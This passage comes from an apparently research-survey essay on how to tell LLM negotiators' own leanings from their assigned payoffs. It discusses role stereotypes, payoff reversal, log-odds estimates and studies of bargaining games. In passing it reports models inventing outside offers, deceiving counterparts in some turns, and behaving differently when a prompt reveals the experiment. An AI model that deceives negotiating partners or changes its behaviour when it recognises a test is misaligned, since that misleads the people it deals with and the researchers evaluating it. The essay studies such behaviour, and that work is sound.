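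Role text brings in associations that the researcher never wrote down. Wang and colleagues found that giving a model an occupation changed its decisions in 48.3% of comparisons, compared with 26.3% for traits such as age or gender. They also cite evidence that a model playing a member of some group tends to resemble an outsider's description of that group. A model cast as a company may therefore give in once the town protests, as companies do in newspaper stories.

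Role text can also affect competence. In *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (2026), personas irrelevant to the task lowered GPT-4o-mini's performance by up to 19%. A researcher can test for a stereotype by keeping the payoff table the same and replacing "the company" with "Party A". Concessions that depend on the stereotype should then become rarer.

Honesty training raises a different problem because it restricts a negotiator's methods without changing its goals. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, lists honesty among the qualities it aims for. A model trained this way may get a worse deal because it refuses to bluff, even though its preference for the better deal is as strong as its table requires.

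*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) describes a negotiation in which GPT-5.2 needed at least $1.20 for two pounds of bananas and the buyer was willing to pay up to $2.00. The seller told the buyer its true minimum but kept bargaining, declined the buyer's improved offer of $1.40, and sold at $1.55. Disclosing the minimum probably weakened its position, but its refusal of $1.40 is evidence that it still wanted a higher price.

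If honesty is the cause, the shortfall should shrink when the two sides exchange only offers, because neither side has to say anything untrue. Honesty explains the factory case poorly, because the company can hold out for "no filter" without bluffing. Honesty also doesn't constrain every model equally. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that models invented outside offers, OpenAI's o4-mini most often. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, buyers disclosed private information truthfully in about half of their turns and deceptively in 1.4% or 4.0%, depending on the type of buyer. These rates are rough, because a language model assigned the labels and human readers did not validate them.

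Finally, the model may recognise the experiment. Researchers who study people call the resulting problem experimenter demand, in which participants guess the study's purpose and behave as they think it calls for. Wang and colleagues list minimising it among the standard principles of laboratory economics, and note that a multiple-choice format may help a model infer the purpose. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested models on classic psychology experiments in 41,904 trials across seven designs. Some of the classic effects appeared only when the prompt named the experiment.

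That result suggests running the factory negotiation twice, once as a plain business task and once with a line that describes it as a study of environmental values. If the concessions occur only with the line, the model is probably responding to that description. The researcher can also state the expected result in one run and its opposite in another, to see how much such hints change the model's choice. However, post-training teaches a model to do what its user seems to want, so it may be hard to find any model behaviour free of experimenter demand, which in people is a distortion of ordinary behaviour.

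### Putting a number on the content

Payoff reversal lets the researcher estimate how much the content of an option counts, in points. The method works with odds. If a model chooses the strict filter 95% of the time, the odds are 95 to 5, or 19 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 19 is 2.94. The estimating equation is

*log-odds of choosing an option = a × (payoff difference) + b × (content)*.

The payoff difference is the points for the strict filter minus the points for "no filter". Content is 1 for the strict filter or whatever label replaces it. The coefficient *a* is the weight of one point, and *b* is the pull toward the strict filter that the points don't explain.

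The numbers that follow are invented. In one version, the strict filter pays 40 points more, and the model chooses it 95% of the time. In the other, it pays 40 points less, and the model still chooses it 25% of the time. This gives two equations:

*2.94 = 40a + b*

*−1.10 = −40a + b*

Adding them gives *b* ≈ 0.92, and subtracting them gives *a* ≈ 0.051. Dividing *b* by *a* gives about 18, so the content counts about as much as 18 points. The researcher then repeats both versions with neutral labels.

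| Option names | Chosen when it pays 40 more | Chosen when it pays 40 less | *a* | *b* | Content in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Strict filter" and "no filter" | 95% | 25% | 0.051 | 0.92 | 18 |
| Neutral labels | 90% | 10% | 0.055 | 0 | 0 |

With neutral labels, the model picks the worse option 10% of the time, whichever option that is. This error is symmetric, but a researcher who ran only the version in which the strict filter is worth fewer points would have mistaken it for part of the model's leaning toward that filter. The weight of a point is nearly the same in both rows, so the real names haven't made the model respond much less to its table.

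The second row also helps check for anchoring and agreeableness. If the town still asks first, and just as insistently, for the option that stands in for the strict filter, a model that follows first offers or tends to agree should favor that option under any name, making *b* positive in both rows. But a town that can't mention pollution has less to say, so its messages should contain no arguments in either version.

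Zhang and colleagues justify adding the two influences on this scale by treating the chance of an action as proportional to the product of two weights, one for how strongly the role calls for the action and one for the model's own willingness to take it. The odds between two actions are then a product of two ratios, and taking the logarithm turns that product into a sum. The term with *a* comes from the role, and *b* comes from the model. This assumes that the model's own willingness is the same in every role, which is part of what the researcher wants to find out.

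Two measurements always fit two unknowns perfectly, so the factory numbers can't test the equation. A third version that gives both options the same points could. The payoff term then vanishes, and the equation predicts that the model will choose the strict filter 72% of the time. If the real figure is far from 72%, the "18 points" estimate means little. The estimate also applies only to the payoff scale the researcher used, since Han and colleagues found that multiplying all payoffs by a constant changed models' choices.

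The precision of *b* also depends on the number of runs. With 100 runs of each version, the 95% interval for *b* goes from about 0.4 to 1.4, which corresponds to a value of 10 to 26 points for the content. With 20 runs of each, the interval includes zero. Buchanan and Foster avoid repeated runs by having the model answer with a single token, the smallest unit of its output. The model computes a score for every possible token, and the difference between the scores for the two answers is the log-odds. This works for a choice between two listed options, but a negotiation reaches its result through many messages.

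Economists use the same ratio to measure what people will pay for a feature of a product. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had models choose between hotel rooms in 240 pairs that differed in price, view, floor and other features. They fitted an equation of this kind and used the price coefficient to express the value of each feature in money. Larger models gave usable estimates, generally higher than those for human guests. The researchers excluded four smaller models because they kept choosing the first room listed or seemed to prefer higher prices. The factory calculation would fail in the same way if *a* were zero or negative, so the researcher should check that the model responds to points before converting anything into them.

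### How neutral a label can be

*Same Game, Different Story* (2026) gives an exact condition for changing the names in a game without changing the game. Each action *a₁* or *a₂* gets exactly one new name, *ℓ₁(a₁)* or *ℓ₂(a₂)*, and each player *i* earns the same as before:

*uᵢᶠ(ℓ₁(a₁), ℓ₂(a₂)) = uᵢ(a₁, a₂)*.

The condition guarantees equal payoffs, but a model may still prefer one of the new names. When *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) listed option B before option A, the models' bias stayed with the letter instead of the position. A researcher who always calls the strict filter "option B" could therefore be measuring a preference for the letter. She needs to rotate both the labels and their order, and can add a term for each to the equation. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) always presented option A before option B in its main experiment,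 and lists this as an unresolved question.

Smith warned experimenters against naming the good. Neutral labels remove the leaning, but they may also lead a model to treat the problem as a different kind of task. In *GT-HarmBench* (2026), models played more selfishly when explicit payoffs were added to a realistic scenario, and they cooperated more when the context was richer. A model might therefore ignore pollution under neutral labels because the exchange looks like a mathematics problem.

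A useful intermediate step is to keep the story and change only its vocabulary. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) keeps the role text and payoffs fixed and describes the same actions in standard game terms, moral terms or terms of risk. In the factory case, using the label "equipment type 2" would remove the word "strict" and any mention of pollution but leave the company and the town in the story.

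### The model's leaning or the role's stereotype

Even a precise estimate of *b* doesn't show whose preference it is. One model may favor clean air in any role. Another may have no such preference, but have learned that companies in stories about polluted towns eventually install the filter. Both models would choose the strict filter more often than their points warrant under either version of the payoffs, and neutral labels would remove the effect in each model. A model that thinks it is taking a test of environmental values would behave the same way.

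Swapping roles can help separate the model's own leaning from the stereotypes attached to each role. The researcher has the model play the town with the payoff table that the company had, so that only the role changes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that *b* is 0.92 for the company and 1.52 for the town. If the two stereotypes are equally strong and pull in opposite directions, the model's own leaning is the average, 1.22, and each stereotype moves *b* by 0.30. But that assumption could easily be wrong. If models have learned that modern companies like to look green, both stereotypes pull toward the filter, and the average overstates the leaning.

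Having each model play both buyer and seller is practical on a large scale. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* describes a tournament of 15,000 negotiations in which five models each played both roles against every model. Testing both roles also guards against the simpler mistake of taking a model's bias toward buyers or sellers for skill or generosity. *LLM Rationalis?* reports that GPT-4o-mini consistently favored buyers and GPT-4.1-nano sellers.

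She can also hold the role fixed and change the model. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (Roytburg and Ippolito, 2026) did this on a simulated social network by rotating models through the same set of personas. With four models on the network, the model behind an account explained 31.7% of the variation in comments per post, and the persona explained 5.6%. The same design can be used for negotiation, although popularity on a social network is very different from a negotiated deal. If *b* differs widely between models that play the same company, the role text alone can't be responsible, but the models could still have learned different stereotypes of a company.

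The most informative test compares *b* with the unassigned baseline across many issues. A researcher might take 30 choices like the filter, measure each model's log-odds without a role or payoffs, and then estimate *b* for each choice inside the role. If leakage is the cause, choices with a stronger baseline should have a larger *b*, and models with a stronger baseline on a given issue should show more leakage on it. A stereotype would not produce this pattern unless it happened to agree with the model's own leaning issue by issue. The slope also measures how much of the leaning the role suppresses. If *b* rises by 0.3 for each unit of the baseline, the role suppresses most of the leaning but not all.

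*ANIMASK* comes close to this comparison. At each of 3,846 decisions, Zhang and colleagues removed the character's personality and goals, kept its name, location and factual memories, and let the model choose again. In about three quarters of the cases they analysed, this default choice already fitted the role, so those cases could not show whether the model was following the role or its default. Where the default and the role differed, five models followed the role 54 to 68% of the time, and Gemini 3.7 Flash did so 36% of the time. The default was weaker than the role required at about one decision in six and stronger at one in ten, which is better evidence of caution than the misses at the top of the scale. But the stories have no payoffs, so we cannot measure that caution in points.

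The comparison assumes that the baseline is unassigned. When Zhang and colleagues ran whole stories without personas, the model at first inferred its character from the scenes it had already read. A baseline taken halfway through a negotiation would have the same flaw, because the model could infer its role from the transcript. Starting afresh doesn't fully solve the problem. In one condition, Reusens and colleagues gave their models no information about the traveller but still told them to decide on a user's behalf. A choice made under that instruction may reflect a guess about what most users like.

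In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) address such doubts sensibly by comparing what models say they prefer with what they choose to read in a virtual building, then adding costs and rewards. Agreement between the measures makes it less likely that each result is an accident of its prompt. They still have to assume that the choices don't come from a tendency to please people, which could affect every measure. Testing more models provides only limited extra evidence, because models trained on much the same text can share both a leaning and a stereotype.

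## Negotiations with full payoff tables

Most negotiation experiments with language models give every party a complete payoff table. The format comes from the classroom, where teachers of negotiation hand each student a secret sheet of point values before a role-play exercise. When models take the students' places, a researcher can calculate exactly how many points an agent gave up, but finding out why is much harder.

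### Six parties and a sports complex

*Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) adapted one of these exercises for GPT-4 and other models of that time. In one version, a company called Eventix wants to build a coastal sports complex in Aberdeen. It negotiates with the ministry that would fund the project, the city's governor, a workers' union, the neighbouring cities and an environmental group called the Green Alliance. They must settle five issues with three to five options each, which makes 720 possible deals.

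Each party has a secret payoff table, worth at most 100 points, and a threshold. Eventix can earn 35 points from the government grant but only 11 from the rules on environmental harm, and it must not accept a deal worth less than 55. The Green Alliance earns points only from the environmental rules and the location of the buildings. A deal succeeds if it meets the thresholds of at least five parties, including Eventix and the ministry. In the standard game, 55 of the 720 possible deals succeed.

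Eventix opens with its preferred deal. The agents then take 24 turns, four each, and work through their options in a private scratchpad before every message. Finally, Eventix proposes a deal, and the researchers check it against the thresholds. GPT-4 agents succeeded in 81% of games and GPT-3.5 agents in 20%.

This success rate measures how often the group finds a deal that enough parties can accept. It is weak evidence of what any one agent wanted, because a leader counts as successful whether it keeps 90 points or 56.

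Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore also recorded how many points each agent's proposals would earn for the agent itself. But a low figure doesn't show that an agent neglected its assignment. In the standard version, the prompt tells each party that it is "very open to any compromise" that gets it a deal above its threshold. The researchers model such an agent as choosing, among the deals above its threshold, the deal *π* that maximises

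*f(π) = wᵢSᵢ(π) + Σⱼ wⱼŜⱼ(π)*.

Here *Sᵢ* is the agent's own points, *Ŝⱼ* is its guess at the points of another party *j*, and the *w*'s are weights. A compromising agent gives its own points no more weight than anyone else's. If it gives up 20 points to help the union, it may simply be doing what the prompt asked.

The researchers told one GPT-4 agent to be greedy and left its payoff table unchanged. Its proposals then earned it more points than the same role had earned under the compromising prompt. The success rate fell from 81% to 57% when the greedy agent was on the side that wanted more constraints on the project.

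When the prompt told GPT-4 agents to write down three possible deals before choosing one, they tended to pick deals that were good for themselves, and 15% of games succeeded. Without that instruction, they adapted more to the other parties, and 45% succeeded. The same model with the same payoffs can therefore look selfish or accommodating depending on how the prompt organises its reasoning.

### Votes for and against the environment

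Abdelnabi and colleagues also checked for something very close to leakage. They asked whether the agents followed their payoffs or "pretraining biases" that make some options more attractive. They counted how often GPT-4 agents voted for low, intermediate and high levels of environmental protection. Eventix earns most from low protection, and the Green Alliance earns nothing from it.

The votes mostly followed the points. The Green Alliance almost never voted for low protection. Eventix voted for low protection more often and for high protection less often. This rules out an extreme form of leakage, in which GPT-4 would push for high protection whatever its table rewarded, but it is weak evidence against subtler forms.

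The main problem is that each table fits its role's story, so a model could ignore the numbers, play a stereotypical developer, and still vote for low protection fairly often. The study contains some evidence that GPT-4 could have done this. When asked before any negotiation to guess which options the other parties preferred, GPT-4 agents were right 61% of the time. They had seen only their own instructions, which included a few hints about the others' goals. If a model can reconstruct much of a table from the story, votes that agree with the table don't show that it used the table.

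A leaning toward environmental protection would also not show in the Green Alliance's votes, since it agrees with the assignment. Only Eventix's votes could reveal it, and Eventix has good reasons to vote for protection anyway. It loses 4 points by moving from "some harm" to the intermediate option. Even with the strictest option on both environmental issues, it would lose 25 points out of 100, which might be worth giving up for other parties' consent. The prompt also told it to compromise, and Abdelnabi and colleagues give this as the reason the intermediate option was so popular.

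The researchers did not run the payoff reversal described in the previous section. They never gave Eventix points for protecting the seals and whales, or the Green Alliance points for harming them. If Eventix had followed its points more closely when they rewarded protection than when they rewarded harm, that would have been much better evidence of a leaning.

### A proposal worth 49 points

A single concession can be hard to classify. In one transcript, the researchers had told another party to be greedy, and a GPT-4 agent playing Eventix, with a threshold of 55, had to make the final proposal.

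| Issue | Eventix's final proposal | Points | Eventix's best option | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government grant | £1.5 billion | 29 | £2 billion | 35 |
| Location | Onshore | 0 | Offshore | 14 |
| Environmental impact | Enhance the environment | 0 | Some harm | 11 |
| Compensation to neighbouring cities | £200 million | 10 | None | 23 |
| Union share of jobs | One to one | 10 | No preference | 17 |
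| Total | | 49 | | 100 |

In its scratchpad, the agent first listed terms that included the intermediate environmental option, worth 7 points, for a total of 56, just above the 55 it needed. It then switched to the strictest option "to accommodate the preferences of the other parties", which lowered the total to 49. It noted that this was below 55, but reasoned that its total would rise to 59 if the governor and the union agreed to the proposal. In the same reasoning, it called 49 its minimum.

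The agent seems to have been confused. It treated 49 as its threshold in one sentence and 55 in the next, and it hoped for two concessions from the governor and the union that were already part of the deal it had scored at 49.

The agent may also have been too eager to please, since it gave up the 7 points explicitly to suit the others. Because those points concerned the environment, someone looking for leakage toward environmental protection could count the concession as an example.

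But there is also a perfectly selfish explanation. Eventix's prompt promises a bonus of 10 points if all the other parties agree, and 49 plus 10 is 59. According to the scratchpad, the governor and the union were the ones holding out. The deal needs at least one of them to pass. If one is sure to agree, and *p* is the chance that the other does too, the proposal is worth

*49 + 10p*

points on average. No deal at all is worth 55, so the gamble pays if *p* is above 0.6. The agent never mentions the bonus, however, and a gambler should have noticed that the 56-point version offered the same bonus at no risk, unless the stricter option was needed to win everyone over.

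Another transcript from a greedy game makes a stable leaning toward generosity less likely. The leader calculated that a deal would give it 44 points, which was too low, so it asked for a larger grant and lower compensation until it reached exactly 55. It still kept the strictest environmental option. An agent that favors environmental protection might well recover its points on other issues, but so might one whose counterparts were united on this issue.

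GPT-4 rarely made proposals like the 49-point one. In the standard game, 1.4% of its proposals fell below the proposer's own threshold, compared with 19% for GPT-3.5. Abdelnabi and colleagues treat this rate as a measure of correct calculation. The transcripts support this for GPT-3.5, whose agents looked up the wrong scores and compared totals with their thresholds incorrectly. But a deliberate gift would also count as a miscalculation under this measure.

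### Averaging over both sides

Davidson and colleagues worried that the wording of their rental negotiation game might favor one party, or that whoever spoke first might gain an advantage. They had each model play both parties from both starting positions and averaged the results. This is the right way to rank models, because an advantage that comes with a role cancels out.

Averaging a model's scores across roles also hides any leaning toward one side. In an invented example, a model favors tenants and so scores 0.6 as the tenant and 0.4 as the landlord. Its average is 0.5, the same as that of a model that scores 0.5 in both roles. The difference between the roles would be more useful for studying leanings, although it could still come from the payoffs or the wording.

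Davidson and colleagues also measured what they call internal faithfulness. Each agent wrote down in a private note what it would accept on each issue. The researchers counted an offer as unfaithful if it was worse for the agent than its own stated limit. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both scored 0.91 out of 1, and Claude 2 scored 0.79.

This measure helps show when a concession happens. An agent that records its limit and then offers more has departed from its plan between the note and the message. The measure would miss a leaning that affects the limit itself. If a landlord's agent decides at the outset that a low rent is acceptable, all its generous offers will match its notes, and it will look perfectly faithful.

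### Opening offers and familiar numbers

Researchers mostly tested Davidson's games and the sports complex game on models that are now several generations old. NegotiationArena, a test platform that Bianchi and colleagues introduced in 2024, has three simpler games. *The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025) reran them with newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to find out whether better general reasoning makes models bargain alike.

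In the first game, a seller with a cost of 40 meets a buyer who can pay up to 60, and each tries to get the best price. Every model played 120 games in each role. Claude 4.5 Sonnet earned the second-highest payoff as a seller but did poorly as a buyer. Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to beat its opponents in both roles, and GPT-4.1 mini did badly in both. These differences appeared even though the models were assigned the same goal, and they matter to anyone choosing a model to bargain over prices.

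Ríos and colleagues also varied the gap between the seller's cost and the buyer's limit from 10 to 90, with each model playing against itself. The seller got the larger share when the gap was small, and the buyer began to get it at a gap of about 50 for Claude and 65 for Gemini. The researchers suggest that Gemini places a higher subjective value on the item when it is selling, which would be a kind of intrinsic preference.

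A simpler explanation fits the same numbers. The seller can't see the buyer's limit, so it doesn't know the size of the gap. If it always settles for about 25 above its cost, it will get more than half of any gap below 50 and less than half of any gap above 50. Gemini's crossover would correspond to a habit of asking for about 32 above cost. Neither habit requires the model to value the item. The seller also opened every game, so the effect of its role can't be separated from the effect of moving first.

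The study gives some direct evidence of such habits. In another 100 games per model, the researchers drew the seller's cost at random between 20 and 40 and the buyer's limit between 60 and 80. The opening prices clustered on multiples of 5, especially 50, instead of varying smoothly with the cost. The models' tendency to return to 50 when the payoffs give them no reason to is a preference of a sort, but it presumably reflects familiarity with round numbers more than any wish about how the deal should turn out.

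Final prices in these games closely followed the opening ones. To compare games with different costs and limits, Ríos and colleagues rescaled each price *p* as

*(p − seller's cost) / (buyer's limit − seller's cost)*,

so that 0 is the worst acceptable price for the seller and 1 is the best. The rank correlation between the rescaled opening and final prices, which would be 1 if the two put the games in exactly the same order, was 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini. The researchers interpret this as anchoring.

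The rescaling may exaggerate the effect. Suppose two models open at 50 and settle at 48 in every game, whatever the cost and limit. With a cost of 20 and a limit of 60, the rescaled prices are 0.75 and 0.70. With a cost of 40 and a limit of 80, they are 0.25 and 0.20. The rescaled prices correlate perfectly, even though the actual prices never changed and the opening can't have influenced anything. Since real openings clustered on 50, part of the measured correlation could come from the rescaling.

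*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* avoids the problem by comparing actual prices. Two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including price, model, colour and warranty. In 123 agreements on a sedan, the final price had a strong positive correlation with the first price either side proposed, but was only weakly related to the weight of price in either side's payoffs.

That weak relation is a sign of poor bargaining. Every buyer wants a lower price, but some gain more from it than others. If price matters a great deal to the seller and little to the buyer, both do better with a high price and concessions to the buyer on other issues. Agreements between good negotiators should therefore depend on how much price matters to each side. In this game, agreements depended largely on the first number mentioned, so the final price is an unreliable guide to either the assigned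 preferences or the model's own.

### The helpful car seller

The car study is more informative about concessions, because the researchers drew new payoffs for every negotiation. A buyer might prefer a truck in one run and a sedan in the next, and its preferred colour also changed. Over many runs, no car or colour is consistently worth more points, which has much the same effect as reversing the payoffs. A researcher could use such data to check whether the model favours white cars, for example, more often than its payoffs warrant. The check wouldn't work for price, because the buyer's payoffs always favour a lower one.

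In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, one side, both or neither received a ranked list of what the other side wanted, with 100 negotiations in each condition. Each side's score ranged from 0, the point at which it should walk away, to 1, its ideal contract. When only the seller had the list, its score fell from 0.446 to 0.402, and the buyer's rose from 0.650 to 0.719.

The language model's written reasoning identified the other side's priorities early and mostly correctly. But when sellers made concessions on what they thought the buyer wanted, they typically gained nothing on their own priorities in return. When the two sides wanted different options, such as for the product's model or interior, buyers got their way in 63 to 91% of cases, and the sellers who gave in didn't get a noticeably higher price.

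The study calls this a failure of strategy. Agreeableness would produce much the same behavior, but the same model played both sides, and as the buyer it tended to hold back what it thought the seller valued. A general wish to please should have made the buyer more accommodating too. The pattern better fits stereotypes of the two roles, an obliging salesperson and a hard-headed customer. The seller may also have treated the list of the buyer's "critical" and "important" wishes as requests to fulfill. Models trained to follow instructions might do that whenever the other party is a customer.

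The researchers tried to repair the strategy by requiring both agents to state, before each offer, what they would give and what they wanted in return. This had no clear effect on the deals' efficiency, and among informed agents the share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 20%. This requirement should have helped if the sellers had merely forgotten to ask for something in return, so weak planning over several turns and a tendency to oblige both remain possible causes.

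The scoring can't distinguish between them. Each side's walk-away point equals its worst feasible contract, so almost any deal beats no deal, and the threshold never reveals when an agent gives away too much, whereas Eventix's threshold of 55 did.

### Supply contracts and a calculated rational share

A low score is easier to interpret if the researcher knows what a rational agent would have earned. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* supplies such a figure for supply contracts. A seller makes a product for 30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for 60. The buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, while the seller considers both equally likely. They bargain over a quantity *q* and a total payment *T*. The prompts give formulas in place of a payoff table:

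*seller's profit = T − 30q*

*buyer's profit = 60 × (units the buyer expects to sell) − T*.

Each side also has a discount factor, which sets how much of its profit's value remains after each round of bargaining. A factor of 0.9 preserves 90% of the value per round, and a factor of 0.4 preserves 40%. An impatient negotiator, one with a low factor, is in a weak position because it loses more from delay. The researchers used these figures to calculate how two rational players with correct beliefs would divide the profit, and compared that division with the results for nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba.

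The models all divided the profit more evenly than rational players would. When the buyer was impatient and the seller patient, a rational buyer would get about 13% of the profit, but the models' buyers got 40.2%. With the patience reversed, a rational buyer would get about 91%, but the models' buyers got 70.9%.

The models may have responded too weakly to the discount factors, which would explain the results at least as well as the well-known taste for equal splits. On a straight line through the two results, the models' shares change by only about 39 points for every 100 points of change in the rational share, and the two shares are equal where the buyer gets about 58%. A taste for equality should pull the shares toward 50%, though two averages over nine models can't show which explanation is right. Working out how much bargaining power a player loses with a factor of 0.4 takes several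 steps of reasoning about future offers. However, the compression appeared in all nine models, including the most capable ones, which one would expect to handle those steps better.

The average split also differed between companies' models. When models played against themselves, buyers got an average of 40% of the profit with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. A shared tendency toward equal splits doesn't explain these differences.

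The highest figure, 91% for Qwen3-Max, came from the model bargaining with itself, so it could reflect a tough buyer or a soft seller. Against other companies' models, Qwen3-Max kept only 27% of the profit as a seller. As a buyer, it got 61% from a Gemini seller, which is good but far below 91%. Most of its advantage as a buyer in self-play therefore came from its own softness as a seller.

All models in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* received the same prompts, and the paper warns against reading their shares as "prompt-free estimates of intrinsic bargaining bias". It lists training data, reward criteria and safety tuning among the possible causes of the profiles, and notes that its design can't tell them apart. The profiles also depend on how the models communicate. When the researchers removed the messages and allowed only numerical offers, GPT-5-mini's share as a buyer against itself rose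 from 41.9% to 51.3%. The payoffs were the same, so something in the messages had been helping sellers.

The study comes closest to finding a cause in its analysis of contracts that lose money for one side. The prompts told agents to reject such contracts, but each company's weakest model agreed to them in 19.2% of negotiations on average, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and none for the strongest. The researchers acknowledge that an agent may have miscalculated, failed to check the rule or disobeyed it.

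Miscalculation seems the more likely explanation here. In 109 of the 138 cases, the buyer paid more than it could expect to earn back. The buyer has to work out expected sales under uncertain demand, while the seller only has to multiply the quantity by 30. Nearly all the bad contracts came from the two models that don't reason step by step before answering. Miscalculation doesn't explain the generous divisions among the stronger models, because those models almost never broke the rule.

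### Coloured chips, with people for comparison

A game without a story removes some of the possible causes. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, by Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), three players trade coloured chips. Each starts with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone, and each player has a private, randomly drawn value between $0.10 and $1.00 for every other colour. Players can't send messages. They take turns proposing a swap, which the other two accept or decline.

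The colours work much like neutral labels, and the value of a blue chip varies by player and game, so a player's own preferences about the content of a deal can hardly affect the results. Players also can't wear each other down by argument, because they don't exchange messages.

The researchers recruited 216 people and paid them what they gained from trading. They then gave the same starting positions to separate groups of GPT-4o agents, Gemini 1.5 Pro agents, and programs that calculated the most profitable offer from what they had learned about the others' values. In the game with three colours, GPT-4o agents achieved 62% of the highest possible total gain and people achieved 59%. The programs achieved 74 to 80%, depending on the number of colours.

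GPT-4o traded differently from people, though this isn't visible in those totals. People tended to offer as many chips as they asked for. The models often offered more than they asked for, in extreme cases five chips for one, and proposed more trades that would leave them worse off. A player who offers five chips worth $0.30 each for one worth $0.90 would lose $0.60. The other models usually accepted such offers, so the chips still moved to players who valued them more, and the group's total stayed respectable. Total gain measures how well a group allocates its chips, so one player's loss doesn't reduce it if another player gains at least as much.

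Qian and colleagues state that preferences in their game are "fully induced", so any difference in behavior must come from the players. Smith's argument supports this for the people, who took home the money, but it is only an assumption for the models, which earned nothing. The models may have been generous because they had a different strategy for the same goal, or because they never fully adopted the goal.

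The researchers suggest that the concessions may come from training on cooperative dialogue, a tendency toward cautious responses, or a learned aversion to unequal outcomes. They say their analysis can't separate reasoning limits from social norms or built-in biases. When they examined which decisions players had reason to regret, they left out trades that lost the player money, because such trades might come from reciprocity, signalling or error. That was reasonable for their purpose, but it means we learn least from the study about offers that lose the proposer money, which are the best place to look for a generous leaning.

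Both models date from the first half of 2024, and newer ones may well be less generous. The researchers also tried Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, but these couldn't reliably propose valid trades.

People's behavior in this game should also make us cautious about treating every departure from the points as peculiar to models. Even anonymous strangers playing for real money followed a fairness norm of swapping equal numbers of chips, regardless of what the chips were worth. In a survey after the game, 112 answers mentioned maximising profit, but 56 mentioned collaboration.

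### Telling a model not to be fair

A researcher who suspects that models are too accommodating can easily tell them not to be in the prompt. Abdelnabi and colleagues told the saboteur in one version of their game to "not care about being fair or accommodating others". Such an instruction rests on the assumption that the model would otherwise care. The assumption may be right, but an experiment that always includes the instruction can't test it.

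The saboteur did propose deals that were good for itself and bad for the group. But this can't all be attributed to the instruction, because the researchers had also changed the assignment so that the saboteur earned more if the talks collapsed than from any possible deal, and had told it to isolate one of the other parties. Even an agent with no leaning toward fairness should have changed its behavior just as much.

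To measure the effect of such a line, the researcher has to keep the payoffs fixed and run the negotiation with and without it. Suppose the factory company from the earlier sections agrees to the strict filter in 25% of runs, but only 5% when the researcher adds "do not default to balanced outcomes". A natural interpretation is that the line suppressed a leaning toward balanced outcomes that had accounted for the other 20 percentage points.

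But the line may also have reduced careless mistakes by reminding the model to check its table, or it may have suggested a ruthless character for the model to play. A line that doesn't mention fairness, such as "check the points before you accept", would help test for the first effect. If that line also brings the figure down to 5%, the model probably wasn't favoring fairness to begin with.

The second effect could make an agent perform worse. A model that has learned to associate unfairness with toughness might turn down an equal split even when that split is the best available deal in its payoff table. When Abdelnabi and colleagues told Eventix to be greedy in the sports complex game, the success rate fell from 81% to 27%. They still told it to aim for an agreement, and any deal above 55 points would have been better for it than no deal.

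Someone who only wants an agent to hold out for a better price may not need to know why a line in the prompt works. Much of the work with full payoff tables may not need to explain its results either. It can establish how well a model pursues an assigned goal under a given prompt, and that two models with the same goal get different results, both of which are useful to know before letting an agent sign anything. But when a model gives up points, the table only shows how many. To attribute the loss to the model's intrinsic preferences, a researcher would also have to know how often the model picks the equal split or the strict filter when nobody has assigned it a goal.

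## Choices where no preference has been assigned

To measure what models prefer when no preference is assigned, researchers have asked them to divide money, choose between two states of the world, or work toward an outcome they had chosen earlier. The division games are the best known and the hardest to interpret, because mentioning a sum of money in a prompt already suggests a goal.

### Dividing a pot of money

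Cook and colleagues gave ten open models a version of the dictator game in which the second player can refuse the offered share. If the second player refuses, the first player keeps the whole pot, so a first player who cares only about money should offer zero.

The researchers described the game in three ways. In the first prompt, they wrote that the pot "must be divided between us", which made the user the other player. In the second, they described Players A and B and told the model that it was Player A. In the third, they asked the model to advise Player A and added that A's objective was to get as many points as possible. Only this adviser prompt assigned a goal, so we can compare the same models with and without one. The table gives average offers, calculated from the researchers' regression estimates for prompts that didn't ask for a reason.

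| Model | Advising A, goal stated | Playing A, no goal | Dividing with the user, no goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% | 46% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 44% | 16% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 51% | 29% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30% | 44% | 36% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35% | 47% | 34% |
| Mistral v0.3 | 44% | 49% | 49% |
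| Phi 4 | 52% | 45% | 54% |
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 54% | 51% |

Scout and the two Mistral Small models advise A to give away almost nothing, but offer about half when they play A themselves. A stated goal seems to remove most of their generosity. But the role changes along with the goal, and a model might be generous as a player but careful when advising on somebody else's money.

OLMo 2, Phi 4 and Mistral v0.3 recommend a roughly even split even when the prompt says that A wants as many points as possible, which calls for offering zero. This looks like leakage, because the advice stays close to what the models do without an assignment, but their explanations suggest that they may have misunderstood the game. Phi 4 defended an offer of 40% partly on the grounds that offers of 40 to 50% "are commonly accepted". Acceptance matters in the ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both players with nothing,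 but here A loses nothing if B refuses. Even Gemma, which offered zero, explained that it was counting on the other player to accept something rather than nothing. A model that confuses the two games may offer half to protect its own payoff.

Cook and colleagues also ran a game in which A proposes a split and B chooses which share to take. All the models they tested on it proposed a nearly even split, which is correct because A will end up with the smaller share. But an even split is also the fair and habitual answer, so this check can't rule out that the models were splitting evenly out of habit.

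### Whose money the model is dividing

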